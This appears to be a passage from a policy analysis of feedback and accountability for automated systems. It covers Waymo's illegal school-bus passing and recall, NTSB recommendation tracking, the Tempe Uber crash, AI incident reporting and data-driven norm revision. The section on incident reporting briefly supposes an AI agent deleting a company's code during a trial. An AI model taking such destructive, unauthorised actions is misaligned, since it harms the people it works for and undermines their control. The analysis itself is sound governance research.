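Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars followed two rules that could conflict. They had to stop for school buses, and they had to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. The second rule had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September,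 a car waiting for a school bus could register that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

The first known case dates from 22 September. That day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, after media reports of the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

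By October, cameras on the Austin school district's buses had recorded 12 violations by Waymo vehicles that illegally passed them, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. On 29 October, a lawyer for the district asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem. Waymo's engineers had identified the cause that month, and a company safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

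Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that there had been 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five had happened since Waymo's letter. In one of them, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

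Those five violations are weak evidence for the district's conclusion that the update was not working, because the rollout was not complete until 17 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old software. A violation on 1 December is much stronger evidence. The bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute when a Waymo car passed it, the district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

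On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles.

The word "recall" is misleading for software. All 3,067 cars had received the update more than three weeks before the filing, and none went back to a garage. The filing created a public record of the defect and its remedy but did not change how the cars drove. Its chronology lists 12 citations, the last from 14 November, and does not mention the violation of 1 December.

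### The wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented violation happened after the recall, on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described it in a preliminary account published in March 2026, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*. The NTSB is a federal body that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

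A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. A member of staff in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them hit anybody.

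The headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, attributes the incident to human error, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The remote worker's answer was certainly wrong, but "human error" would end the inquiry at the lowest level. Waymo could make a repair by retraining the worker. It could change a requirement, for example by having two people confirm that a bus's signals are off, or by showing staff a longer video. Or it could change the norm so that nobody in a remote office may send a car past a stopped school bus.

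The November update, as the recall report describes it, would not have prevented this violation. It dealt with cars that drove on to get out of a bus's way. This car stopped and moved only after a person gave it the wrong information. The recall report does not mention remote assistance.

On 3 December, 40 days before the incident on East Oltorf Street, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria the software or a staff member uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked about software changes and how Waymo decides to restrict its operations or ground its fleet, so the request covered several levels at once.

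### Which level each response reached

| Response | Level | Who could decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update, November 2025 | System, including a requirement about which rule takes priority | Waymo | Complete by 17 November, but violations continued |
| Recall, December 2025 | None, since it recorded the update | Waymo, reporting to NHTSA | No further change to the cars |
| New instructions for remote staff | Requirement, or norm if staff may no longer send a car past a stopped bus | Waymo | NHTSA asked about the existing criteria; the recall did not cover them |
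| No driving at school bus times | Norm | Waymo, at the district's request | Waymo refused |
| Change to the duty to stop | Norm, in state law | Texas legislature | No finding pointed to a fault in this duty |

The software update can be classified as single-loop or double-loop learning, depending on whose rules are considered. The August release had changed the cars' predictions, so one possible repair was to restore the old ones. The remedy Waymo reported went further and addressed the conflict between the two rules, so that a car would no longer prioritize moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. This changed a rule for Waymo's engineers, and in that sense it was double-loop learning. Relative to Texas law it was single-loop, because the law had always required the cars to wait.

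The law was clear about what drivers must do, but the penalty for a violation was small. Austin's tickets were $300 each, so tickets for all 19 violations would have cost Waymo $5,700. Failing to answer the regulator's letter could have cost it up to $27,874 a day. A legislature that wanted to change Waymo's behaviour could keep the duty to stop as it is and change the consequences for companies that ignore it.

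### Whether to stop driving at school times

The district and Waymo disagreed most sharply over operating hours. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes to the software and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. In January, after the violation on East Oltorf Street, the district again asked Waymo to stop driving when students were using the buses. By the middle of that month, the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

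When Waymo announced the recall, it refused to suspend service and said its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

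The two sides were applying different norms. The district's norm was that a car must never pass a stopped school bus, which is what the law says. Waymo also compared its cars with people, and its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. The comparison is relevant because five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and if Waymo withdrew its cars, some of its passengers would travel with drivers who do the same. No operator, human or automated, can guarantee perfect obedience, and the district's demand would have closed the service for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours.

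But a driver who passes a school bus can't use a better-than-average record as a defence, and it is not obvious why a company should be able to. A fault in shared software can also appear in thousands of cars at once, unlike one driver's bad habit. The district was asking for a temporary restriction while the company worked on a known fault, and Waymo has accepted such restrictions elsewhere. In 2026, when some of its cars were at risk of driving into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA's recall notice. When cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix, according to another NHTSA notice.

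Waymo could reply that those faults had no remedy yet, while the school bus fault did. This was a fair answer in mid-November, but the violation of 1 December weakened it, and the violation of 12 January weakened it further. The January violation happened at 7:55 a.m., within the hours that the district had asked Waymo to avoid. A restriction on hours would have prevented it even though nobody had foreseen a wrong answer from a remote office. Unlike a repair, a cautious norm can protect people from faults that engineers have not yet found, but it also stops every trip that would have gone well.

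### The federal investigations

Neither federal body has reached a conclusion. The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and later added a violation from 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported. It intends to issue safety recommendations but has not published its final report. In the commentary *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, expected the report to take 12 to 24 months.

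NHTSA has moved from asking whether Waymo's vehicles have a defect to asking whether the remedy worked. On 6 November 2026 it closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will assess whether Waymo's software update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo said that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding that the update failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

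Most of the incidents happened after the update, so it did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty release had been on most of the cars for only about two months before the update was complete, while the period afterwards could be up to a year. Austin's figures suggest some improvement. The district counted 19 violations by 20 November, about 1.5 a week, and five more in the following eight weeks, which included the winter holidays. Neither count accounts for how many stopped buses the cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in December 2025, because it is needed to calculate the rate of violations per stopped bus.

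Waymo's statement about citations also has limits. A violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall. Whether that would help depends on what caused the later incidents. If cars are still driving on to get out of a bus's way, Waymo's engineers need to change the software further. If remote staff are giving wrong answers, a second update to the same rule would not fix the fault, and Waymo would have to change what it allows those staff to decide.

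## Who must answer a finding

NHTSA can fine Waymo for leaving its questions unanswered. The NTSB has no such power, so its recommendations will have an effect only if their recipients respond. Each finding in a feedback link therefore needs a named recipient who has a reason to reply.

Verdiesen borrowed a design for this link from development aid. Accident investigators have an older one that demands more of the recipient.

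### A framework from development aid

Verdiesen calls the route from the review stage back to interpretation "still a gap that needs to be filled". The dissertation fills it with the Five-Point Systems Framework, which Gigler and colleagues at the World Bank published in 2014. They designed it for development agencies that want feedback from the people their projects are meant to help. The Living Library's *Closing the Feedback Loop*, a summary of the World Bank book on the subject, mentions four projects that used technology to give citizens a say in primary health care in Karnataka, India.

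A feedback loop in this sense has three steps. The agency shares information, people give feedback, and the agency acts on it and tells them what it has done. The framework lists five things that an organisation has to settle before the loop can work:

| Component | What the organisation has to settle | Verdiesen's answer for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the feedback should achieve | Lessons from a review change the values, norms or requirements before the next deployment |
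| People | Who gives feedback, and who monitors it, responds and acts | A forum gives it, and a committee that reviews new weapons does the rest |
| Process | What kind of feedback, and how often | Information on whether the system met the criteria set before deployment, at intervals that depend on the forum |
| Tools | Which technology to use, from village meetings to the internet | Advanced computer systems, since everyone involved has access to them |
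| Environment | Which formal and informal norms affect who takes part | A wide range of participants, for whom the benefits of taking part balance the costs |

The forum determines the form and timing of the feedback. A parliamentary inquiry might end in a report with directions, a trial in a court order, an audit in a list of recommendations, and a professional review in advice. Political reviews follow a mission or an incident, trials follow a violation of the law, audits follow a request, and professional reviews follow a breach of an internal rule. Verdiesen concludes that nobody can set a timetable for this feedback in advance, except perhaps for weapon reviews, which states could standardise and carry out more often. Apart from the routine evaluation after a mission, feedback therefore arrives only when something has visibly gone wrong or somebody has asked for it.

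The framework is useful as a checklist because a ministry that works through it has to name someone to act on each finding, which nobody did in the surveillance drone example. But the framework was designed for a different purpose and leaves some gaps when applied to weapons.

Gigler and colleagues distinguish four types of feedback: complaints, suggestions, monitoring and satisfaction. Verdiesen drops this typology because it assumes users or customers, and an autonomous weapon has none in the ordinary sense. But people live under the weapon's flight path, and feedback limited to compliance leaves out their complaints, which may be the only sign that a norm is bad.

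The role of non-governmental organisations is also unclear, because Verdiesen excludes them as forums but wants them to take part in the feedback process. The two positions are compatible if these organisations may sit on a committee that someone else convenes but may not start a review themselves. An organisation that had documented civilian deaths would then have to persuade a parliament, court or auditor to take up its evidence. Verdiesen excludes these organisations because they cannot impose sanctions, but neither can many ombudsmen, whom Verdiesen accepts.

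The evidence for the framework comes from a literature review and the World Bank's practice. For weapons, Verdiesen has tried it only on the invented attack in which an average confidence of 99% hid one person's lower score, and writes that it still needs validation. The exercise shows that someone can fill in all five headings for a weapon, but the headings are so general that someone could do the same for almost any organisation. It therefore shows little about whether a finding would reach the people who must answer it.

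The most serious gap is in the rules for replying to a finding. The original loop ends with the agency telling people what it did. In Verdiesen's version, the committee has the job of "monitoring, responding and acting", but it has no deadline, need not give reasons for rejecting a finding and keeps no public record of its answer. Verdiesen cites earlier research on aid, which found that managers' incentives appear to be the biggest barrier to feedback systems. Committee members who want to avoid an awkward finding could leave it unanswered without breaking any rule.

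### Recommendations with an address and a deadline

Aviation has dealt with this problem more thoroughly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for investigating crashes in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), whose current edition took effect on 28 November 2024. Under Annex 13, investigators work to prevent accidents and leave it to others to apportion blame or liability.

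Investigators also have to direct their recommendations to somebody. Annex 13 requires states to address them, where appropriate, to the investigation authorities of the other states concerned, and to ICAO itself when its own documents are involved. An ICAO meeting paper on drafting says a recommendation should never create a presumption of blame and should rest on strong evidence and a clear chain of cause and effect. It should also make sense by itself, because the person who has to act on it may not know the accident. The accident reports that left their recommendations unconnected to any finding would not meet these criteria.

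National laws add a duty to reply. In the United States, the U.S. Code section *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* gives the Secretary 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing. The Secretary must say whether they intend to adopt it in full, in part or not at all. South Africa's *Civil Aviation Regulations, 2011* also allow 90 days for a reply to a recommendation from abroad, and require reasons if the country will take no action.

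Britain has the same deadline. *What is a Safety Recommendation*, a guide from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), explains that recipients do not have to act, but must say what they will do and when, or explain why they will do nothing. The AAIB then has 60 days to assess whether the reply is adequate. Without this second deadline, a recipient could satisfy the law with an evasive reply.

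The NTSB assesses replies too, and publishes the result. According to its page on *Safety Recommendations*, it has issued more than 15,800 since 1967. It sends each one to the organisation best able to act and tracks it until it is closed, which usually takes several years. While a recommendation is open, the NTSB rates the recipient's response as acceptable or unacceptable, or records that it is still waiting for one. Under its *Status Definitions*, archived in 2008, the NTSB can close a recommendation when the recipient has done what it asked, done more, or met the aim another way. It can also close one as unacceptable when the recipient disagrees and there is no further evidence to offer.

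By this measure, recipients usually comply. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) counts 113 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and 12 closed as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 90%. The page on safety recommendations gives lower totals for the same year, 67 and nine, but a similar rate, 88%. In an older series, *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the rate stayed between 80% and 83% from 1988 to 2008.

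These rates flatter the recipients, because they leave out every recommendation that is still open. The figures for federal transport agencies in 2025 show how much this can hide:

| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Still open, response unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
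| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other transport agencies | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

NHTSA's acceptance rate for the year is 100%, based on five recommendations, but the NTSB considers NHTSA's responses to 62 others unacceptable. In the 12 months to September 2024, the NTSB issued 141 recommendations and closed 48 as acceptable, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*. At the end of that period, 1,113 recommendations were still open, including 440 about highways.

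Even an accepted recommendation may change less than it appears to. After a freight train carrying hazardous materials derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the NTSB asked the county's emergency management agency to update its plans. One lesson was that firefighters need to know quickly what a train is carrying. The agency revised its plan, and the NTSB considers the recommendation fully implemented. But the agency has no legal power over emergency services, so the plan only recommends passing on the list of cargo.

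A duty to reply also does not guarantee a useful answer. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Secretary of Transportation acted at once on urgent recommendations that the NTSB issued that March. The NTSB's final report in early 2026 contained 50 more. The Air Current reported that the FAA, in letters published in May, said it had fully addressed seven of the nearly three dozen recommendations it received and planned to fully address more than half by the end of 2027. Its replies on some of the others were vague. In July, the NTSB complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed.

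The record of recommendations also leaves out changes that organisations make before an investigation ends. After a light rail vehicle overran the end of the track at Norristown, Pennsylvania, in May 2025, the transit authority worked with investigators and cut the approach speed at such stations from 15 to 5 mph before any final report. The NTSB counted 356 "safety actions" across its work in 2025. An organisation that can change its own rule may not need a recommendation, so the duty to reply matters most when somebody else has to act.

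### What became of the Tempe recommendations

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in the first fatal crash involving a test vehicle under automated control. The NTSB summarised its findings in a letter to the regulator, *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. The person in the driver's seat was distracted. Arizona had no process for checking whether a company's tests were safe, and did not develop one after the crash.

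Uber made one repair without waiting for the NTSB. It worked with Volvo to keep the car's collision avoidance system running while the automated system was driving. The NTSB's six recommendations, issued in late 2019, were mostly about the norms for testing. Their outcomes appear on two of its web pages, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, and *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*:

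| Recipient | Recommendation | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated driving on public roads | Open, response unacceptable |
| NHTSA | Evaluate these assessments and check that they include adequate safeguards | Open, response unacceptable |
| Arizona | Require companies to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing the risks | Open, awaiting response |
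| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Encourage states to adopt both of these measures | Closed in December 2020, acceptable |
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Finish setting up a system for managing safety | Closed in April 2024 |

The association could do what the NTSB asked without any state changing its rules. The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber more than four years after issuing it, and by then another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit. The closing date alone does not show that anyone carried out the recommendation, because the NTSB can also close a recommendation when it finds the response unacceptable.

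NHTSA learned of the recommendations on 11 December 2019 and answered on 6 March 2020, four days before the deadline. NHTSA (2020) declined to require the assessments "at this time". It argued that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more consensus, and asked the NTSB to rate its response as acceptable. By February 2021, the NTSB had rated it unacceptable, and the rating had not changed five years later.

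NHTSA's reason applies better to the recommendation that it evaluate safety plans than to the one that it make companies submit them. A regulator needs some standard to evaluate a plan, but it can require plans without one, and reading them might have helped it develop a standard. The voluntary approach gave it little to read. In FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, the NTSB investigator Ensar Becic noted that only 23 of the 66 companies with permits to test in California had submitted an assessment. He said some were detailed and technical, "while some are marketing brochures".

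The refusal also blocked a later recommendation. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to check, when it evaluated the assessments, how well companies had planned for school buses. But NHTSA was not evaluating them, and the NTSB still lists NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Five years later, Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses in Austin. Accepting the recommendation might not have prevented this, since the immediate cause was a software release in August 2025 and the recommendation concerned test vehicles. But the NTSB had already raised the question of how driverless cars behave around school buses, and NHTSA had no process for putting it to the companies.

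The NTSB's record shows no answer from Arizona. The duty to answer within 90 days applies to the federal Secretary of Transportation, not to states or private companies. One comparison cannot prove that the duty made the difference, but NHTSA did give reasons that others could examine and dispute. Neither Arizona nor NHTSA adopted the norms that the NTSB recommended.

### Blame and learning

The NTSB and ICAO separate recommendations from blame because investigators depend on what people tell them. A pilot who expects to lose a licence for admitting a mistake has a reason to keep quiet, especially if nobody else noticed it.

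The size of the problem depends on how likely the fault is to be discovered anyway. Suppose a company faces a fine of $100,000 for a fault whether it reports the fault or the regulator discovers it, and an unreported fault has a 10% chance of discovery. Reporting costs $100,000, while hiding the fault costs $10,000 on average. To make reporting cheaper, the regulator would have to cut the fine for reported faults below $10,000 or raise the fine for hidden ones above $1 million. If the chance of discovery is only 1%, the fine for hiding has to exceed $10 million. The calculation leaves out conscience, reputation and lawsuits, but it suggests that punishment most discourages companies from reporting near misses, which leave no victim and little evidence, whereas a fatal crash on a public road will come to light whatever the fine.

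Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reach a similar conclusion from reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They note that one system could in theory serve both learning and accountability, but such systems are rare because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. A voluntary scheme for companies to report to their regulator, for example, will fail if the prospect of fines deters them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that policymakers may need a separate system for each goal. For AI, one could be a voluntary scheme for sharing information, like those in aviation, and another could let citizens report harms for a regulator to audit.

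American pilots already have a scheme like this. They can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA, which can suspend their licences, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Critics of this approach object that learning without consequences lets companies escape responsibility. The response to Tempe partly supports this objection. Companies faced no punishment for what they wrote in voluntary safety assessments, yet most of those with Californian permits did not write one. The NTSB told NHTSA that its reliance on voluntary guidance showed a willingness to let manufacturers define safety. These assessments are a poor test of confidential reporting, because companies publish them and have a commercial reason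 to make them look good. But they do show that companies need more than the absence of a penalty to report candidly. They also need a reason to report, such as a legal duty or the prospect of learning from competitors.

People can still be punished when learning is separated from blame. American law bars the NTSB's conclusions from evidence in civil suits for damages, but victims can still sue, and prosecutors can bring charges using their own evidence. In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

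Someone who knew about the crash only from the criminal case could conclude that one inattentive person had caused it. In its recommendation letter, the NTSB instead named Uber's inadequate safety culture and the lack of requirements for managing the risks of testing. When reviewers look for someone to punish, they may settle on the person closest to the accident, and their findings may never reach the people who set the norms. Conversely, a company may report a fault to a protected scheme to keep it out of court. Lawmakers can limit this by protecting the report but leaving the underlying evidence, such as logs and emails, open to prosecutors and victims.

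### Incident reports about AI

The conflict between blame and learning is only one of the choices that face anybody designing a reporting system for AI. Wei and Heim describe seven:

- the goal, which may be learning or accountability
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the reports concern safety, rights or security
- how far a danger must have developed, from a hazard inside the system to actual harm
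- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter is named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does with a report, such as sharing it, publishing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action

Whether a review system is meant for learning or accountability affects most of its other design choices. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's code during a trial and engineers restore it from a backup. A system for learning would collect the engineers' account of this near miss, and might promise them confidentiality and send the report to a body that cannot fine their employer. If the code were lost for good, a system for accountability would also need the customer's account and the power to audit the developer.

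More than one kind of reporter is useful even when the goal is clear. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of them. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% already received from elsewhere. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including mechanics and flight attendants. Knowledge of AI failures may be just as scattered, because one company may train a model, another build a product on it, and a third use the product.

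Public databases of AI incidents collect mostly what outsiders can see. Wei and Heim find that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents and have too little support from industry and government. By contrast, the American database of dam failures draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations. Eight of the nine industries Wei and Heim examined also had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

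Reports alone do not determine who has to change a norm. The recipient in Wei and Heim's framework might share a report with every developer and do nothing more, which would suit a system designed for learning. Someone still has to investigate the serious cases, identify the norm at fault and send a recommendation to the body that controls it. Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as immature.

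Some researchers have proposed an independent body for this work. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. The US government set up a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. Some of its members came from technology companies, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025. An AI investigator would need better protection from the government and the industry it examines. It would also need legal access to a developer's logs, since an AI failure may leave no physical wreckage.

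An investigative body for AI would need someone to act on its recommendations. When the NTSB finds a fault in the rules for aircraft, it can address the FAA, which can change those rules and must answer within 90 days. The United States has no comparable federal regulator for general-purpose AI, so many recommendations would have to go to developers or individual states. Neither has a duty to reply under the transport law, so lawmakers who copied the NTSB's powers would also have to extend that duty to companies and states, and decide what happens when a recipient misses the deadline.

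## Working out a revised norm and testing it

A recipient who accepts a recommendation still has to write the new norm. For example, a planner who accepts a recommendation to stop drones disturbing a town must decide which height to put in the rule. Records of past flights can help, because people can judge which flights were acceptable and compare those judgements with what the norm allowed. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which many independently designed agents share an environment, have defined this problem precisely.

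### What a norm has to fit

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) studies norms with three parts: a condition that triggers a ban, a state that the ban forbids, and a deadline that ends it. In the paper's example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a motorway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. Under a drone norm of the same form, a drone that flies over the town may not go below 100 m until it is clear of the town.

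A run records one journey or flight as a sequence of states. It violates the norm if the condition holds in one state and the forbidden state occurs in that state or a later one, before the deadline arrives. Somebody labels each run acceptable or unacceptable. A norm fits the labels if every unacceptable run violates it and no acceptable run does. The revision problem is to change an existing norm so that it fits the labels, or at least misclassifies fewer runs.

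Suppose that reviewers have labelled four flights over the town:

| Lowest height over the town | Label | Under the 100 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | Acceptable | Allowed |
| 130 m | Acceptable | Allowed |
| 110 m | Unacceptable | Allowed |
| 90 m | Unacceptable | Forbidden |

The existing norm gives the wrong result for the flight at 110 m. Any limit above 110 m and up to 130 m fits all four labels, so nothing in the records favors 111 m over 130 m. A planner might choose 111 m to change the norm as little as possible, or 130 m to protect residents from flights at untested heights. Asking the reviewers to judge a flight at 120 m would halve the range of possible limits, but some range would always remain.

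A fifth flight descended to 105 m in an emergency, and the reviewers found it acceptable. The limit would have to be at most 105 m to allow this flight and above 110 m to forbid the one at 110 m, so any limit misjudges at least one of the five flights. A limit of 120 m misjudges only one, but so does the old limit of 100 m. Counting errors can't show which limit is better, because it gives the same weight to forbidding an emergency descent as to allowing a flight that disturbs the town.

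The norm needs a new condition, such as "over the town on a routine flight, never below 120 m until clear of it". This fits all five flights, but so would an exemption for Tuesdays if the emergency flight happened to be the only one on a Tuesday. People reject that exemption because they know why the drone descended, a reason that the heights and labels don't include. The new condition also removes every limit in an emergency, although the reviewers have judged only one emergency flight, and that one stayed above 100 m.

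### The labels are value judgements

The flight log alone cannot establish that 110 m is unacceptable. A resident may object to the noise at that height, while a commander may consider the flight a success because the pictures were sharp. If the reviewers side with the commander and relabel the flight as acceptable, the old limit of 100 m fits all five flights and needs no revision. The labels determine what counts as respecting the residents' interests, so the most important decision is how to label the flights, which reviewers do before any calculation.

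The same is true when a computer assigns the labels. In their motorway experiment, Dell'Anna and colleagues labelled a journey acceptable if the vehicle never emitted more than 100 grams of carbon dioxide a second and covered ten kilometres in under 450 seconds, which requires an average speed above 80 km/h. Somebody who cared more about emissions might have allowed a slower journey. The revision program did not receive the thresholds and treated the labels as ground truth.

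A norm can only forbid what an agent controls, and a driver controls speed but not whether a collision happens. If journeys are labelled as having good or bad outcomes, a program can search for a speed limit that separates the two groups even if nobody has worked out how speed causes the outcomes, though it can't distinguish well-chosen labels from careless ones.

### Searching for a better norm

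When the norm is a single height limit, a planner can sort the flights by height and look for a gap. The search becomes hard when the condition, the forbidden state and the deadline can each combine many facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a flight, such as whether it takes place at night or whether the drone carries a camera, can combine in more than a million ways.

*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) proves that deciding whether any conditional norm fits a set of labelled runs is NP-complete. Checking whether a proposed norm fits is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. Finding the smallest change to an existing prohibition that makes it fit is NP-complete too.

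The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a search for a norm. Solving the puzzle means setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list has at least one true part out of three. The proof represents each variable by two states, one for "true" and one for "false", and constructs runs that force exactly one of them to act as a deadline. Each clause becomes an acceptable run in which the states for its three parts come between the trigger and the forbidden state. The norm allows this run only if at least one of those states ends the ban before the forbidden state occurs. A fitting norm therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an efficient way to find norms would also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

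Sometimes no fitting norm exists. Suppose a drone may pass over a courtyard for one recorded step but not hover there for two. A conditional norm of this kind can't distinguish the two runs, because they contain the same states in the same order and the norm can't count repetitions. Somebody would have to add a new fact to the log, such as "over the courtyard for more than one step".

Because a perfect search is impractical, Dell'Anna and colleagues use a heuristic that often finds a better norm but does not guarantee the best one. Their program generates candidates in three ways. It can weaken a norm so that it forbids less, for example by narrowing the condition or ending the ban earlier. It can strengthen a norm so that it forbids more. It can also alter a norm by combining such changes, as the drone planners do when they raise the limit and exempt emergencies. The program builds the changes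 from facts in the recorded runs and caps the number of combinations. It then picks the candidate with the highest accuracy, which is the share of runs that the norm classifies correctly.

The researchers tested the program on 100 simulations of a ten-kilometre motorway, each with 1,500 cars and trucks and a randomly chosen speed norm. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norm. On average, the original norms classified 54% of journeys correctly. Weakening the norms raised this to 56%, strengthening them to 75% and altering them to 78%. Choosing at random among the altered candidates gave 51%, so most of the benefit came from checking candidates against the labels.

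The starting point was low. On average, 52.5% of journeys were acceptable, so a norm that forbade nothing would have been right nearly as often as the originals. An armed force or a car company would probably start with a better norm and have less to gain. The results also depended heavily on which journeys the researchers used for the test:

| Journeys used for the test | Original norms | Altered norms |
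|---|---|---|
| The same journeys that the program learned from | 54% | 78% |
| A quarter of the journeys, held back from the program | 53% | 78% |
| New simulations with no norm in force | 50% | 59% |

Dell'Anna and colleagues attribute the drop to 59% to overfitting, where a rule fits peculiarities of the data it was derived from. The drivers' behaviour had also changed, because no speed limit applied in the new simulations. This matters for any revision, since a new norm is meant to change behaviour. The journeys held back from the program could not reveal this problem because they came from the same traffic as the rest. The researchers also did not simulate the motorway with the revised norms in force, so their results show how well those norms sort recorded journeys, but not whether emissions or travel times would improve if drivers followed them.

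The old norm can also limit what the records contain. If every drone has stayed above 200 m, nobody has evidence about flights at 120 m. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest collecting data under different norms, or under none. This is easy in a simulator, but over a real town it means deliberately exposing people to flights that may prove unacceptable.

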